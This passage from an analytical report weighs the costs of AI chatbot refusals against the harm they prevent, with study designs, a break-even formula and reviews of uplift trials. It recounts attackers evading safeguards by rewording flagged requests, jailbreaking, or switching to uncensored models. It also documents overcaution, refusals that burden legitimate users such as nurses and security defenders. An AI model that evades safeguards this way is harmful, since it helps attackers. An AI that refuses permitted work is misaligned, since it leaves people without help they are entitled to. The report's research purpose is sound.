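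The analysis covered 308 people, and the team plans to reach 1,200. Claude accounted for 2.8% of their chatbot use. If the same share of people used Claude, the 308 would include about nine Claude users, and perhaps none of them would meet a refusal in a given month. The volunteers also had to use Chrome on Windows, have shopped online recently and run no ad blocker, and most came through Facebook advertisements. Probably few of them install uncensored models at home. Such records also leave out developers who use an API and people who work in a desktop app, as Search Engine Journal notes of another web panel.

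Researchers can learn more from a small panel by imposing the restriction themselves. Aridor (2022), in *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, had 410 participants install parental-control software, then blocked Instagram or YouTube on their phones for one or two weeks without the companies' help. People who lost Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps. Those who lost YouTube spent more time on apps they installed during the block, which suggests some had no ready substitute. The sample was too small to estimate precisely what share of use moved from one particular app to another.

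An extension could similarly replace a chatbot's harmless answer with a realistic refusal from time to time and record where the participant went next. Researchers would never have to answer a risky request, and each participant would see several refusals, so researchers would not have to wait months for one to occur naturally. Aridor told participants that they might lose a non-essential app but not which one, and a refusal study could obtain consent in a similar way. The study would have to exempt urgent questions, especially medical ones, and show participants the withheld answers afterwards. Some participants would suspect that the extension had caused a refusal, and they might wait for the experiment to end instead of opening Gemini. Even with several hundred people, such a study could probably distinguish only broad destinations, such as another chatbot, a search engine or nowhere.

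### Asking people to choose

Choice experiments can cover situations that are too rare or too risky to create. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two imaginary plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people reviewed conversations, in whether the company trained models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choices, and

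value of a feature in dollars = effect of the feature ÷ effect of one dollar on the price

Users would pay most to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, about $11.20 a month, and more when the task was sensitive.

None of the features was a refusal rate, but a researcher could add one, such as "declines about 1 in 20 of your health questions". The result would estimate how much users would pay to avoid refusals, which a provider could compare with how much they would pay for privacy. The analysis would also have to include the "neither" answers. Zou left them out of the estimation, which makes sense for comparing plans, but in a study of refusals they show that a respondent would go without, so dropping them would hide deterrence.

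A choice experiment is better at showing which kinds of refusal people mind most than at predicting how many would leave. People choosing between imaginary plans don't have an urgent need, such as a sick patient waiting, and they may not know how often AI systems currently refuse their requests.

### A study of the August biology update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier and announced no change for other fields. A study could compare biology users with users in other fields before and after that date. There is a recent precedent in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). Google's AI summaries drew on ordinary Reddit communities but not on those with adult content, so the study used the adult communities to estimate what would have happened to the others without the summaries. For the biology update, the equivalent equation would be

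Yᵢₜ = β × biologyᵢ × afterₜ + αᵢ + γₜ + error

Here Yᵢₜ is what user *i* did in week *t*, αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between users, γₜ accounts for anything that affected all users in the same week, and β is the effect of the update.

The researchers should select biology users from people who asked Claude about biology in May, before Fable 5 launched with its broad biology filter. If they picked people who had asked Fable 5 about biology in July, they would miss everyone who had already stopped. The comparison group could be people who asked mainly about history, law or accounting in May. It shouldn't be people who asked mainly about chemistry, cybersecurity or AI development, because Fable 5 launched with restrictions on those too.

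The study would track three outcomes. The first is the return rate, which is the share of the May group that uses Claude in a given week, so a biologist who left in June still counts as absent. The second is use of rival models, which shows displacement. The third is the number of biology questions that both the old and the new classifier would let through. The update did not make these questions easier to ask, so a rise would suggest that people had been censoring themselves. The results might look like this invented example.

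| Outcome | Biology users, before and after | Other users, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Claude that week | 57%, then 61% | 60%, then 61% | +3 points |
| Used a rival chatbot that week | 34%, then 31% | 30%, then 31% | −4 points |
| Never-blocked questions in the field, per 100 users | 40, then 46 | 400, then 420 | +9.5% |

In the first row, biology users' return rate rose by 4 points. Other users' rate rose by 1 point with no change in their filter, so the update accounts for the remaining 3 points. In the last row, the number of questions grew by 15% in biology and 5% elsewhere, so it grew 9.5% more in biology relative to elsewhere (1.15 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.095).

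A rise in never-blocked questions could have causes other than an end to self-censorship. A medical student who returns to have a lab result explained may also ask an easy question about cell division, even if she had never been afraid to ask it. Or she may have been asking Gemini her easy questions in July, in which case the update reversed displacement rather than self-censorship. Data on rival use would help separate these explanations. There may also be few never-blocked questions to count, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

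Detecting the 3-point effect would take more people than a simple trial, because the estimate combines four measured rates, each with its own sampling error. With different people in each period, the study would need about 8,400 per group per period. Following the same people through both periods would lower that number, to about 4,200 if the correlation between each person's behaviour before and after were 0.5. But not everyone in the May group will have asked Fable 5 biology questions. If only half did, the average effect would halve to 1.5 points, and a study with different people in each period would need about 34,000 per group per period.

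### What else changed in August

New models are the most obvious confounder. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which used OpenRouter data, found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks, and that some mostly attract new customers while others take them from competitors. Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, so the period after the update should end on 31 August, which leaves 25 days. The period before the update can't start earlier than 1 July, when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic also switched the fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 at some point between launch and the update. A better fallback makes a flag less disruptive, so the researchers should start counting only after that switch. If a rival released a model in the same weeks that was especially good at biology, the comparison with historians and lawyers would not remove its effect.

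The academic calendar could matter as much. Biology and history students return to university in August and September, but accountants don't, so the researchers should match the groups on how many students they contain. News can also raise interest in one field, as when a disease outbreak leads people to read about viruses. Wikipedia traffic on the same subjects would show whether interest in biology had also risen outside Claude.

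Some professional biologists may have left Fable 5 because they joined Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals looser safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. If the study counted only use of Fable 5, these biologists would look like users who had left Anthropic.

The announcement is harder to handle because it is partly a confounder and partly the thing to be measured. It may have attracted curious people who would have come regardless of how the classifier behaved, though fixing the groups in May excludes new customers. But it may also have been the only way for people who had been holding back to learn that they could ask again. The August data can't separate the effect of better answers from the effect of announcing them.

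The next time a provider loosens a filter, it could randomly assign users to three groups. The first would keep the old filter for two weeks, the second would get the new one without being told, and the third would get the new one and be told about the change. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of meeting fewer refusals, and comparing the last two would show the effect of expecting fewer.

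Two checks would make the August study more credible. First, return rates for biology users and the comparison group should have moved in parallel through July, and rerunning the analysis as if the update had happened on 21 July should give an estimate near zero. Second, the return rate for cybersecurity users should not have jumped on 7 August, because Anthropic kept their safeguards strict. If it did, the cause was probably something other than the biology classifier.

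Anthropic could measure everything in this study except the use of rival systems. A general panel would be an inefficient way to measure that. Zou found that 34% of American AI users had used Claude in the past month. If one in 20 of those users asked it about biology, a panel would need roughly 250,000 AI users to include 4,200 who did. Donated chat histories are more promising because researchers could recruit biologists and medical students directly, and people can donate conversations from months ago. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used histories donated by users of several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Donated histories would still miss people who delete their most sensitive chats or decline to donate them.

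### Answering risky requests for research

A trial that relaxes a filter may give answers to some people who intend harm. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West point out that malicious users could also exploit random moderation. For example, an attacker could open 20 accounts and keep the ones with the looser filter. Providers could reduce this risk by including only established accounts, keeping the assignment secret and leaving out fields where one successful attack could kill many people.

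Delaying a change for some users avoids most of the problem. Anthropic had already decided that its August classifier was safe to release to everyone. If it had given the new version to a random half of accounts two weeks before the rest, those users would have received only answers that the company was about to allow for everyone. The drawback is that legitimate users in the other half would have spent two more weeks with a weaker model.

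Any trial also needs a rule for stopping. *SAGE* (2026) describes experiments on a live mental health chatbot in which an automated system checked the messages from every version. A version that became less safe or more sycophantic could not replace the current one, however many more users it retained. The team rejected one version that gave shorter replies because its sycophancy was about five times the control's, even though its retention was acceptable.

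Such checks work for faults that appear in the text of an answer, but they can't show that a looser filter causes no rare disasters. If 4,200 people get answers from the looser filter and none does any harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400, because the upper limit of a 95% interval after *n* people and no events is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. That would be no reassurance in biology. So before the trial starts, experts have to judge from the answers' content which ones are safe enough to test.

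Kireyev is also concerned that a company could use such measurements to maximise engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests. A provider that publishes how many users it loses because of refusals should therefore publish what those refusals prevented as well.

### Privacy and access to the data

The most useful records are also among the most sensitive. A log of everyone whom a stricter filter would have flagged is a list of people whose questions came close to looking dangerous, though most of them did nothing wrong, and a court could demand it. The provider can reduce this risk by storing a score and the date the user returned instead of the question, and by deleting the link to the account once the follow-up ends. It should also classify conversations with software rather than staff where possible, given how much users will pay to keep human reviewers from reading them.

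Outside researchers also have to protect users' privacy. The users whose chats Kireyev analysed had agreed to make them public but had not specifically expected this kind of study, so he reported results only for groups with at least 500 refused conversations, apart from a few short examples. The team that studied the donated histories kept them on secure university servers and promised to delete them within three years. It also used each company's models to analyse that company's conversations, so that Claude chats, for example, did not pass through OpenAI.

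European law may soon give outside researchers access to some provider data. According to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, making it the first chatbot with that status. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain that vetted researchers can request data from such services to study systemic risks in the EU. A list published by EU DisinfoLab (2025) includes harm to freedom of expression and information among those risks. A study of whether refusals keep people from lawful information would seem to fit that category.

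Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the obligations begin in January 2027 and that it is unclear whether they cover the chat function or only search, which matters because most refusals happen in chat. The right also covers only data, so researchers could ask OpenAI for return rates on either side of a classifier's threshold but couldn't make it run a trial. The designation wouldn't help with the August study, since it doesn't apply to Claude.

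Providers could publish a lot of data without exposing anyone. The most useful release would be a weekly table for each field, showing the number of requests, flags, and people flagged, and the shares of those people who retried and who returned within a week. A provider could leave out any cell with fewer than 500 people. It could also have experts review a random sample of flagged requests and publish the proportion they judged legitimate, which can't be determined from counts of fallbacks.

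A before-and-after study also needs the dates when the filter changed. Outsiders can recover some of these dates. Fortnightly tests by Dai and colleagues detected changes that OpenAI had not announced, which are especially useful to researchers because no publicity accompanies them. Those tests cover social issues, but someone could ask a similar set of harmless biology and security questions every day to date changes to within a day. Browser panels or donated histories could then show what users did before and after each change.

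## When do the costs exceed the harm prevented?

Refusing a kind of request does more harm than it prevents if malicious requests are very rare, or if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Nobody has measured everything needed to say when this happens for a real system. But a short formula shows which quantities matter most, and recent trials and reports on criminals' use of AI give rough values for some of them.

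### The balance for one refused request

Suppose a provider refuses every request of a certain kind, and a share *m* of them come from people who intend harm. The averages per refused request are

harm prevented = m × H × (1 − v − d × r)

cost = (1 − m) × (a × B + s × X)

All the values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Harm if the system answers a malicious request | $100,000 |
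| v | Share of malicious users who get the answer from the system anyway | 0.1 |
| d | Share of malicious users who move to another model | 0.5 |
| r | Fraction of the harm that the other model allows | 0.4 |
| a | Share of benign users left without an answer | 0.4 |
| B | What each of them loses | $20 |
| s | Share of benign users who move to a less guarded model | 0.3 |
| X | Added expected harm from that move | $5 |

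With these values, refusal prevents 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the harm, or $70,000 per malicious request. It costs 0.4 × $20 + 0.3 × $5 = $9.50 per benign request. The remaining 30% of benign users reword the question or find a good answer somewhere safe, at an assumed cost of $0. Refusal therefore breaks even at about one malicious request per 7,400 benign ones (70,000 ÷ 9.50). If malicious requests are rarer than that, the provider would do less damage by answering everybody.

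| Change to the example | Harm prevented per malicious request | Cost per benign request | Benign requests per malicious one at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $9.50 | 7,400 |
| A third of attackers get the answer anyway (v = 0.33) | $47,000 | $9.50 | 4,900 |
| Unserved users lose $200 each (B = $200) | $70,000 | $81.50 | 860 |
| Most attackers switch to an equally useful model (d = 0.85, r = 1) | $5,000 | $9.50 | 530 |
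| The harm is much smaller (H = $1,000) | $700 | $9.50 | 74 |

The formula subtracts v and d × r from 1, so small errors in these terms hardly matter unless their sum is close to 1. In the original example, raising v from 0.10 to 0.14 lowers the break-even figure only from 7,400 to about 6,900. If most attackers switch to an equally useful model, the same change lowers the figure from 530 to about 105.

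A provider deciding how strict to be should apply this test only to the additional requests a stricter setting would block. In the earlier invented example, a wider safety margin blocked about 375 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. At $9.50 each, those extra refusals cost about $3,600, so the wider margin is worthwhile only if H is above roughly $5,100. The original filter blocked about five harmless requests per harmful one, so it is worthwhile if H is above about $70. If H is between those two values, the provider would do better to keep the original filter than to widen the margin.

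### What the formula leaves out

H is an average, and rare catastrophes can dominate it. If one malicious request in a million caused a disaster costing $100 billion and the others caused no harm, H would be $100,000. If the chance were one in ten million, H would be $10,000, and refusal would break even at one malicious request per 740 benign ones. No trial could distinguish between these two chances. An average also gives a disaster that kills a million people the same weight as a million separate deaths, although a society may reasonably pay more to avoid a loss it can't recover from.

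Providers also can't monitor people who leave for other systems. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, points out that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's own computer in this way. This effectively raises r, because a weaker, unmonitored model may allow as much harm as a stronger one whose provider bans attackers and warns their targets.

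The benefit B includes only what the refused user loses. When a chatbot refuses to help a security analyst during a cyberattack, the people whose data she is protecting may lose far more than she does. Suppose that one in 10,000 refusals of benign requests delays the response to an attack and costs other people $1 million. The average cost of refusing a benign request then rises by $100 to $109.50, and the break-even figure falls from 7,400 to about 640.

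Anthropic's safety margin is harder to fit into the formula. Refusing the probably harmless requests inside it prevents almost no harm directly. The benefit is a lower v for nearby harmful requests, so a calculation that included only requests inside the margin would show a pure loss.

Finally, the formula covers only people who asked. It omits the nurse who keeps a legitimate question to herself because she expects a refusal, and the would-be attacker who gives up for the same reason.

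### How much harm a leading model adds

Marginal harm is the harm a system adds beyond what the same person could do with the alternatives. A refusal prevents none if the attacker can do the same damage with other tools. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal risk if it does only what cheap, accessible tools already do, but that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

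Anthropic's findings put r at opposite ends of its range for two kinds of request. In June 2026, a government order took Fable 5 offline after a report that the model had produced code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. For that request r was 1, so refusing it would have prevented no harm.

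Anthropic wanted the government to lift the order, so it had an interest in this result. The test also covers only one demonstration. Anthropic says the less restricted Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so r could be far lower for a long chain of exploits. Anthropic and several partners are now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, so one that only unlocks what weaker models already offer would score low.

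Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities in biology that "they could not find anywhere else", which would put r close to zero. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim. The claim does at least run against Anthropic's short-term commercial interest, because the company used it to justify turning away biologists who would have paid for the model.

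Independent trials have mostly tested older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the ordinary internet.

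Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI got further through the procedures, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

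*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on three of four tests the novices beat experts who had only the internet. The two results are compatible because a model can supply the right answer to a written problem but can't do the physical lab work. In Hong's trial, the models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both studies used models from 2025, so they provide little evidence about Fable 5, which Anthropic believes can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

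Expert-level instructions don't necessarily add much to what a search engine offers. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with a little scientific training planned mass-casualty attacks on paper. Some planned with a model, some used only public tools such as a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In several fields, they rated some of the plans written with AI as equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

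These three trials share a limitation for anyone setting a refusal policy, which is that their control groups had no AI at all. A refused attacker can turn to another model. Adding a group with the best model that would still answer would make it possible to measure r:

r = (success with the other model − success with no AI) ÷ (success with the refused model − success with no AI)

If 10% of people succeeded with no AI, 16% with an open-weight model and 20% with the model that refuses, r would be (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.6.

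In cybersecurity, a small trial suggests that r is well above zero. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to break into a test network. They paired participants by experience and let one person in each pair use a DeepSeek model. People with the model made more valid findings and got into more of the network, though they also attacked more machines that were off limits. The trial didn't include a leading American model, so it can't show how much an attacker loses by settling for DeepSeek. The researchers had a legitimate task, and they chose DeepSeek partly because they expected it to interrupt authorised testing with fewer refusals than other models.

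The value of r also rises over time. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones. If so, refusing something that only the best model can do gives society several months before open-weight models can do it too. Those months help a lot if software companies use them to repair flaws, but little if nobody uses them.

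### Do blocked attackers switch models?

Some attackers continue without the model that refused them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

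Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) says the campaign probably used Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's report links models such as DeepSeek and Qwen to the operators' wider work, but says only that this campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The user had written a detailed plan before asking ChatGPT for help, so the operators may not have needed a replacement model.

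The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but there was little harm to prevent. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had a handful of views each, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI learned all this because the user came back to ChatGPT for editing, and it would have known much less if the refusal had driven him away completely.

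Many attackers don't need to switch to a less safe model, because the one that refused them soon complies. The security company Cisco recovered logs of attackers' prompts, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. In one case, though, an attacker switched from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

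*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Together, the two models flagged only ten of his requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past each flag by rewording, so v was close to 1 for him. Both models are older than Fable 5, and Anthropic has since added much stricter cybersecurity classifiers, so v is probably lower for someone attacking with Fable 5.

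Other estimates of v vary widely. In Hadley's pilot test of requests for help with terrorism, almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help despite their safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. That figure probably overstates how often people defeated a refusal, because it comes from what participants happened to write about their work and many of their questions may not have triggered the safeguards. The researchers also suggest that refusals may prompt determined users to look for other routes, but they didn't measure this.

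Attackers may use several models for reasons unrelated to refusals. A hacker who broke into Mexican government systems used mainly Claude. According to Claims Journal (2026), he turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or he needed more information. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports OpenAI's reply that its tools refused to comply. If both accounts are right, he moved from one model with safeguards to another and met refusals there too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly finds attackers who appear to use several models, as many honest users do.

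Evidence from underground forums is mixed. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* finds a growing preference for uncensored open-weight models, which forum users consider weaker but more predictable and private. For *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied more than 7,400 posts about AI and found that over 77% were about getting around the restrictions of public models. People who had given up on those models would have little reason to discuss how to unlock them. But people who are happy with an uncensored model may have nothing to post, so the posts may understate how many have switched.

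Some users who appear to switch to less safe systems are still using mainstream models. Google Cloud reports that criminal services such as Xanthorox claim to run their own models but depend partly on jailbroken commercial ones. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for such a service may therefore be using a mainstream model through a middleman. If so, he belongs in v, the share who get the answer anyway, rather than in d.

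All these reports overrepresent attackers who overcame refusals, because investigators study attacks that happened and logs that careless criminals left behind. Someone who asked for malware, got a refusal and lost interest leaves nothing for Cisco to recover. The reports show that v and d are above zero, but they can't be used to calculate either share.

### What defenders, providers and analysts want

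After Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack on its systems, several security specialists argued that refusals help attackers. The company's co-founder, Delangue, wrote that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Lukasz Olejnik, a consultant and researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage".

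In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on refusals in security work, the chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group explains that researchers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The article also cites Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat and thinks refusals push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models such as GLM. But the technical director of another firm, Crowdfense, says his company runs its most sensitive work on local models to keep undisclosed flaws secret, so it would presumably do this even if hosted models never refused.

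Olejnik's argument depends on his condition that attackers still have capable models. In the original example, attackers keep 30% of what the refusing model would have given them, while 60% of benign users still get an answer, so the refusal hurts attackers more. If most attackers can switch to an equally useful model, they keep 95%, and Olejnik is right. For routine hacking, Anthropic's own tests and Uren's evidence point towards his view. That evidence doesn't support Delangue's broader demand, because unrestricted models would also give attackers the capabilities that only the best models have.

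ReliaQuest argues that imperfect safeguards still help if they push attackers onto weaker or less reliable tools. Uren describes a similar effect when police shut down the malware that criminals had been using. The criminals moved to other malware, but they had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks. Such friction lowers r even if everyone eventually switches. It also slows defenders, and the delay may hurt an analyst dealing with a live attack more than a criminal who can choose when to strike.

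Uren himself concludes instead that governments should put less effort into demanding strong safeguards and more into securing their own and companies' systems, because the text of a request doesn't reveal the user's intent and open-weight models keep improving. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, wants policymakers to test whether American models are useful for cyber defence before restricting Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused it. Both arguments are about software, which companies can often repair within days. They are weaker for biology, where developing a vaccine or treatment usually takes much longer.

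Anthropic argues for accepting false positives because of that kind of danger, and because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Even a small chance of preventing an epidemic can justify inconveniencing thousands of biologists, but a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any refusal. Evidence on r provides some check on this reasoning. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's help is unavailable elsewhere supports strict biology safeguards, but its finding that eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration gives little support to the stricter cybersecurity classifier it introduced afterwards. The best remaining defence of that classifier is that it keeps attackers further from more dangerous requests.

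Some analysts want access to depend on the user as well as the request. Shrenik Kothari of the investment bank Robert W. Baird told Reuters (via AsiaOne) that companies should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation". This could help when some groups of users send malicious requests more often than others. Suppose one request in 50,000 from verified professionals is malicious, compared with one in 2,000 from everyone else. If the formula gives a break-even point of about one in 7,400, the provider should answer the professionals and refuse the others, so a single rule would be wrong for one of the groups.

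That advantage disappears if attackers get into the verified group. ReliaQuest found a forum seller offering accounts meant for verified security teams, at prices that started at $140 and rose to $600, though it couldn't confirm that the accounts were genuine. In the example, verified professionals send two malicious requests per 100,000. If people using bought accounts added a dozen more, refusing the whole group would become the better choice.

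Verification doesn't always help the people it is meant for. Security researchers told InternetUA that even after they were verified, a model might answer a request in full one day and refuse it the next. A defender who hasn't applied before an attack may get access too late, as Hugging Face did.

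## Which changes to refusals lower the cost?

Providers can make refusals less of a burden on legitimate users by blocking fewer harmless requests, responding more usefully to those they do block, or loosening the rules for users they have vetted. No published study appears to show that any of these changes makes fewer legitimate users give up or switch models. The evidence is mostly ratings and providers' tests of their own systems.

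| Change | User response it should reduce | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower classifiers | All of them | Number of fallbacks, in the provider's tests |
| Partial answers | Giving up, moving elsewhere | Ratings by volunteers and reviewers |
| Better reasons for refusing | Pointless rewording, not asking again | Ratings by volunteers |
| Visible fallbacks | Giving up, moving elsewhere | Nothing published about users' behaviour |
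| Trusted access | Disguising requests, moving to a less guarded model | A few personal accounts |
| Finished results instead of direct access | Moving to a less guarded model | Nothing published about users' behaviour |

Narrower classifiers, such as the one that cut Anthropic's biology fallbacks by 85%, have the clearest benefit because they prevent some refusals altogether.

### Partial answers

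If a nurse asks for a drug's toxic dose, a model could describe the signs of poisoning and explain why failing kidneys make it more likely, without giving the dose. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people feel about answers like this. Their 480 American participants each tried four simulated chatbots and rated two responses from each, for a total of 3,840 sets of ratings. The questions sounded neutral, and the researchers told participants what motive to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for instance, came either from a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or from someone looking for material to offend people.

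GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question in advance: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of related information, a partial answer and a full answer. Participants liked full answers best, even when their imagined motive was malicious. Partial answers lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again, but by less than half as much as bare refusals did. The other two kinds of refusal fell in between.

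The imagined motive alone explained almost none of the variation in ratings, but participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing legitimate ones. The researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in character, and participants had no real need for the answers, such as a patient to treat. They also couldn't reword a question or open another chatbot. Their stated willingness to use the model again is only a prediction of their own behaviour.

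A more serious problem is that the partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. A nurse could mistake one for everything the model knows, which might be worse than a refusal that leads her to check the hospital's drug guide. People gave lower ratings to responses that openly refused and then offered related information, so they may have liked the partial answers partly because they didn't notice that anything was missing. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because the two kinds of response also differed in how much they said about the question itself.

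Partial answers also give attackers some help. In the earlier invented example, a malicious request could do $100,000 of harm. If general information enables 2% of that harm, it adds $2,000 of harm per malicious request. If it also saves the average benign user $4, partial answers are better than flat refusals when there are more than 500 benign requests for each malicious one.

### OpenAI's safe completions

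OpenAI built a version of this idea into GPT-5. It had trained earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same electrical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering specification but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

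In the new method, the model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without working details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on more prompts and receives a reward for each response:

r = h × s

Here *h* is how helpful the response is and *s* is how well it follows OpenAI's safety rules, both scored from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a useful alternative. The rewards for a borderline request might be as follows, using invented scores.

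| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores means no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a bare refusal earns little even though it is safe. OpenAI rewrote its rules on crime accordingly. For example, GPT-5 may describe car thieves' usual methods in broad terms, but not in enough detail to help someone steal a car. If a user says he intends harm, the model should refuse to give even a general description.

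OpenAI built two models that differed only in this training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader found the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. OpenAI also had people compare the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. These raters found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model 30% of the time, and rated the two about equally safe.

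Much of the gain in helpfulness may have gone to malicious users, whose frustration is not a problem. On a four-point scale, the AI grader's helpfulness scores rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. However, the grader tended to label arguable cases as malicious, so some of the gain on malicious prompts probably reached legitimate users. A separate test on 620 biology prompts is more encouraging, because helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

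The helpfulness averages also leave out every response that the grader judged unsafe. A licensed fireworks technician would have found o3's full answer the most useful, but the averages exclude it. GPT-5 declined to give him the figures and pointed him to the manufacturer's data sheet and the relevant safety standards. Safe completions therefore help legitimate users whom the old system would have refused, but they are less useful to some whom it would have answered.

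The public also gets a safety benefit. Among responses that broke the rules on biology prompts, the grader rated 14.7% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. The models are from different generations, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

If a model judges its own answer rather than the user's phrasing, users should gain less by rewording a request, and honest people would have less reason to hide their purpose. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't measure whether users stayed longer, although OpenAI has the records to measure it.

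Partial answers still seem uncommon. When Li and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, only 4% of the responses to harmful prompts were partial answers, not counting refusals that contained useful alternatives. Training may be one reason. Zheng and colleagues found that in older systems, the reward models that developers use to score responses during training often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal but steering the model towards explaining it and offering a safe alternative.

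### Giving a reason

Most of the 16 models usually gave ethical reasons for refusing, calling the request harmful, illegal or improper. Li and colleagues argue that giving such reasons blames the user, whereas citing the provider's rules places responsibility on the provider. They warn that moral criticism may leave people feeling ashamed or provoked in sensitive situations. A nurse who is told that poisoning people is wrong can tell that the system has treated her as a possible poisoner, and she may hesitate to ask it anything similar.

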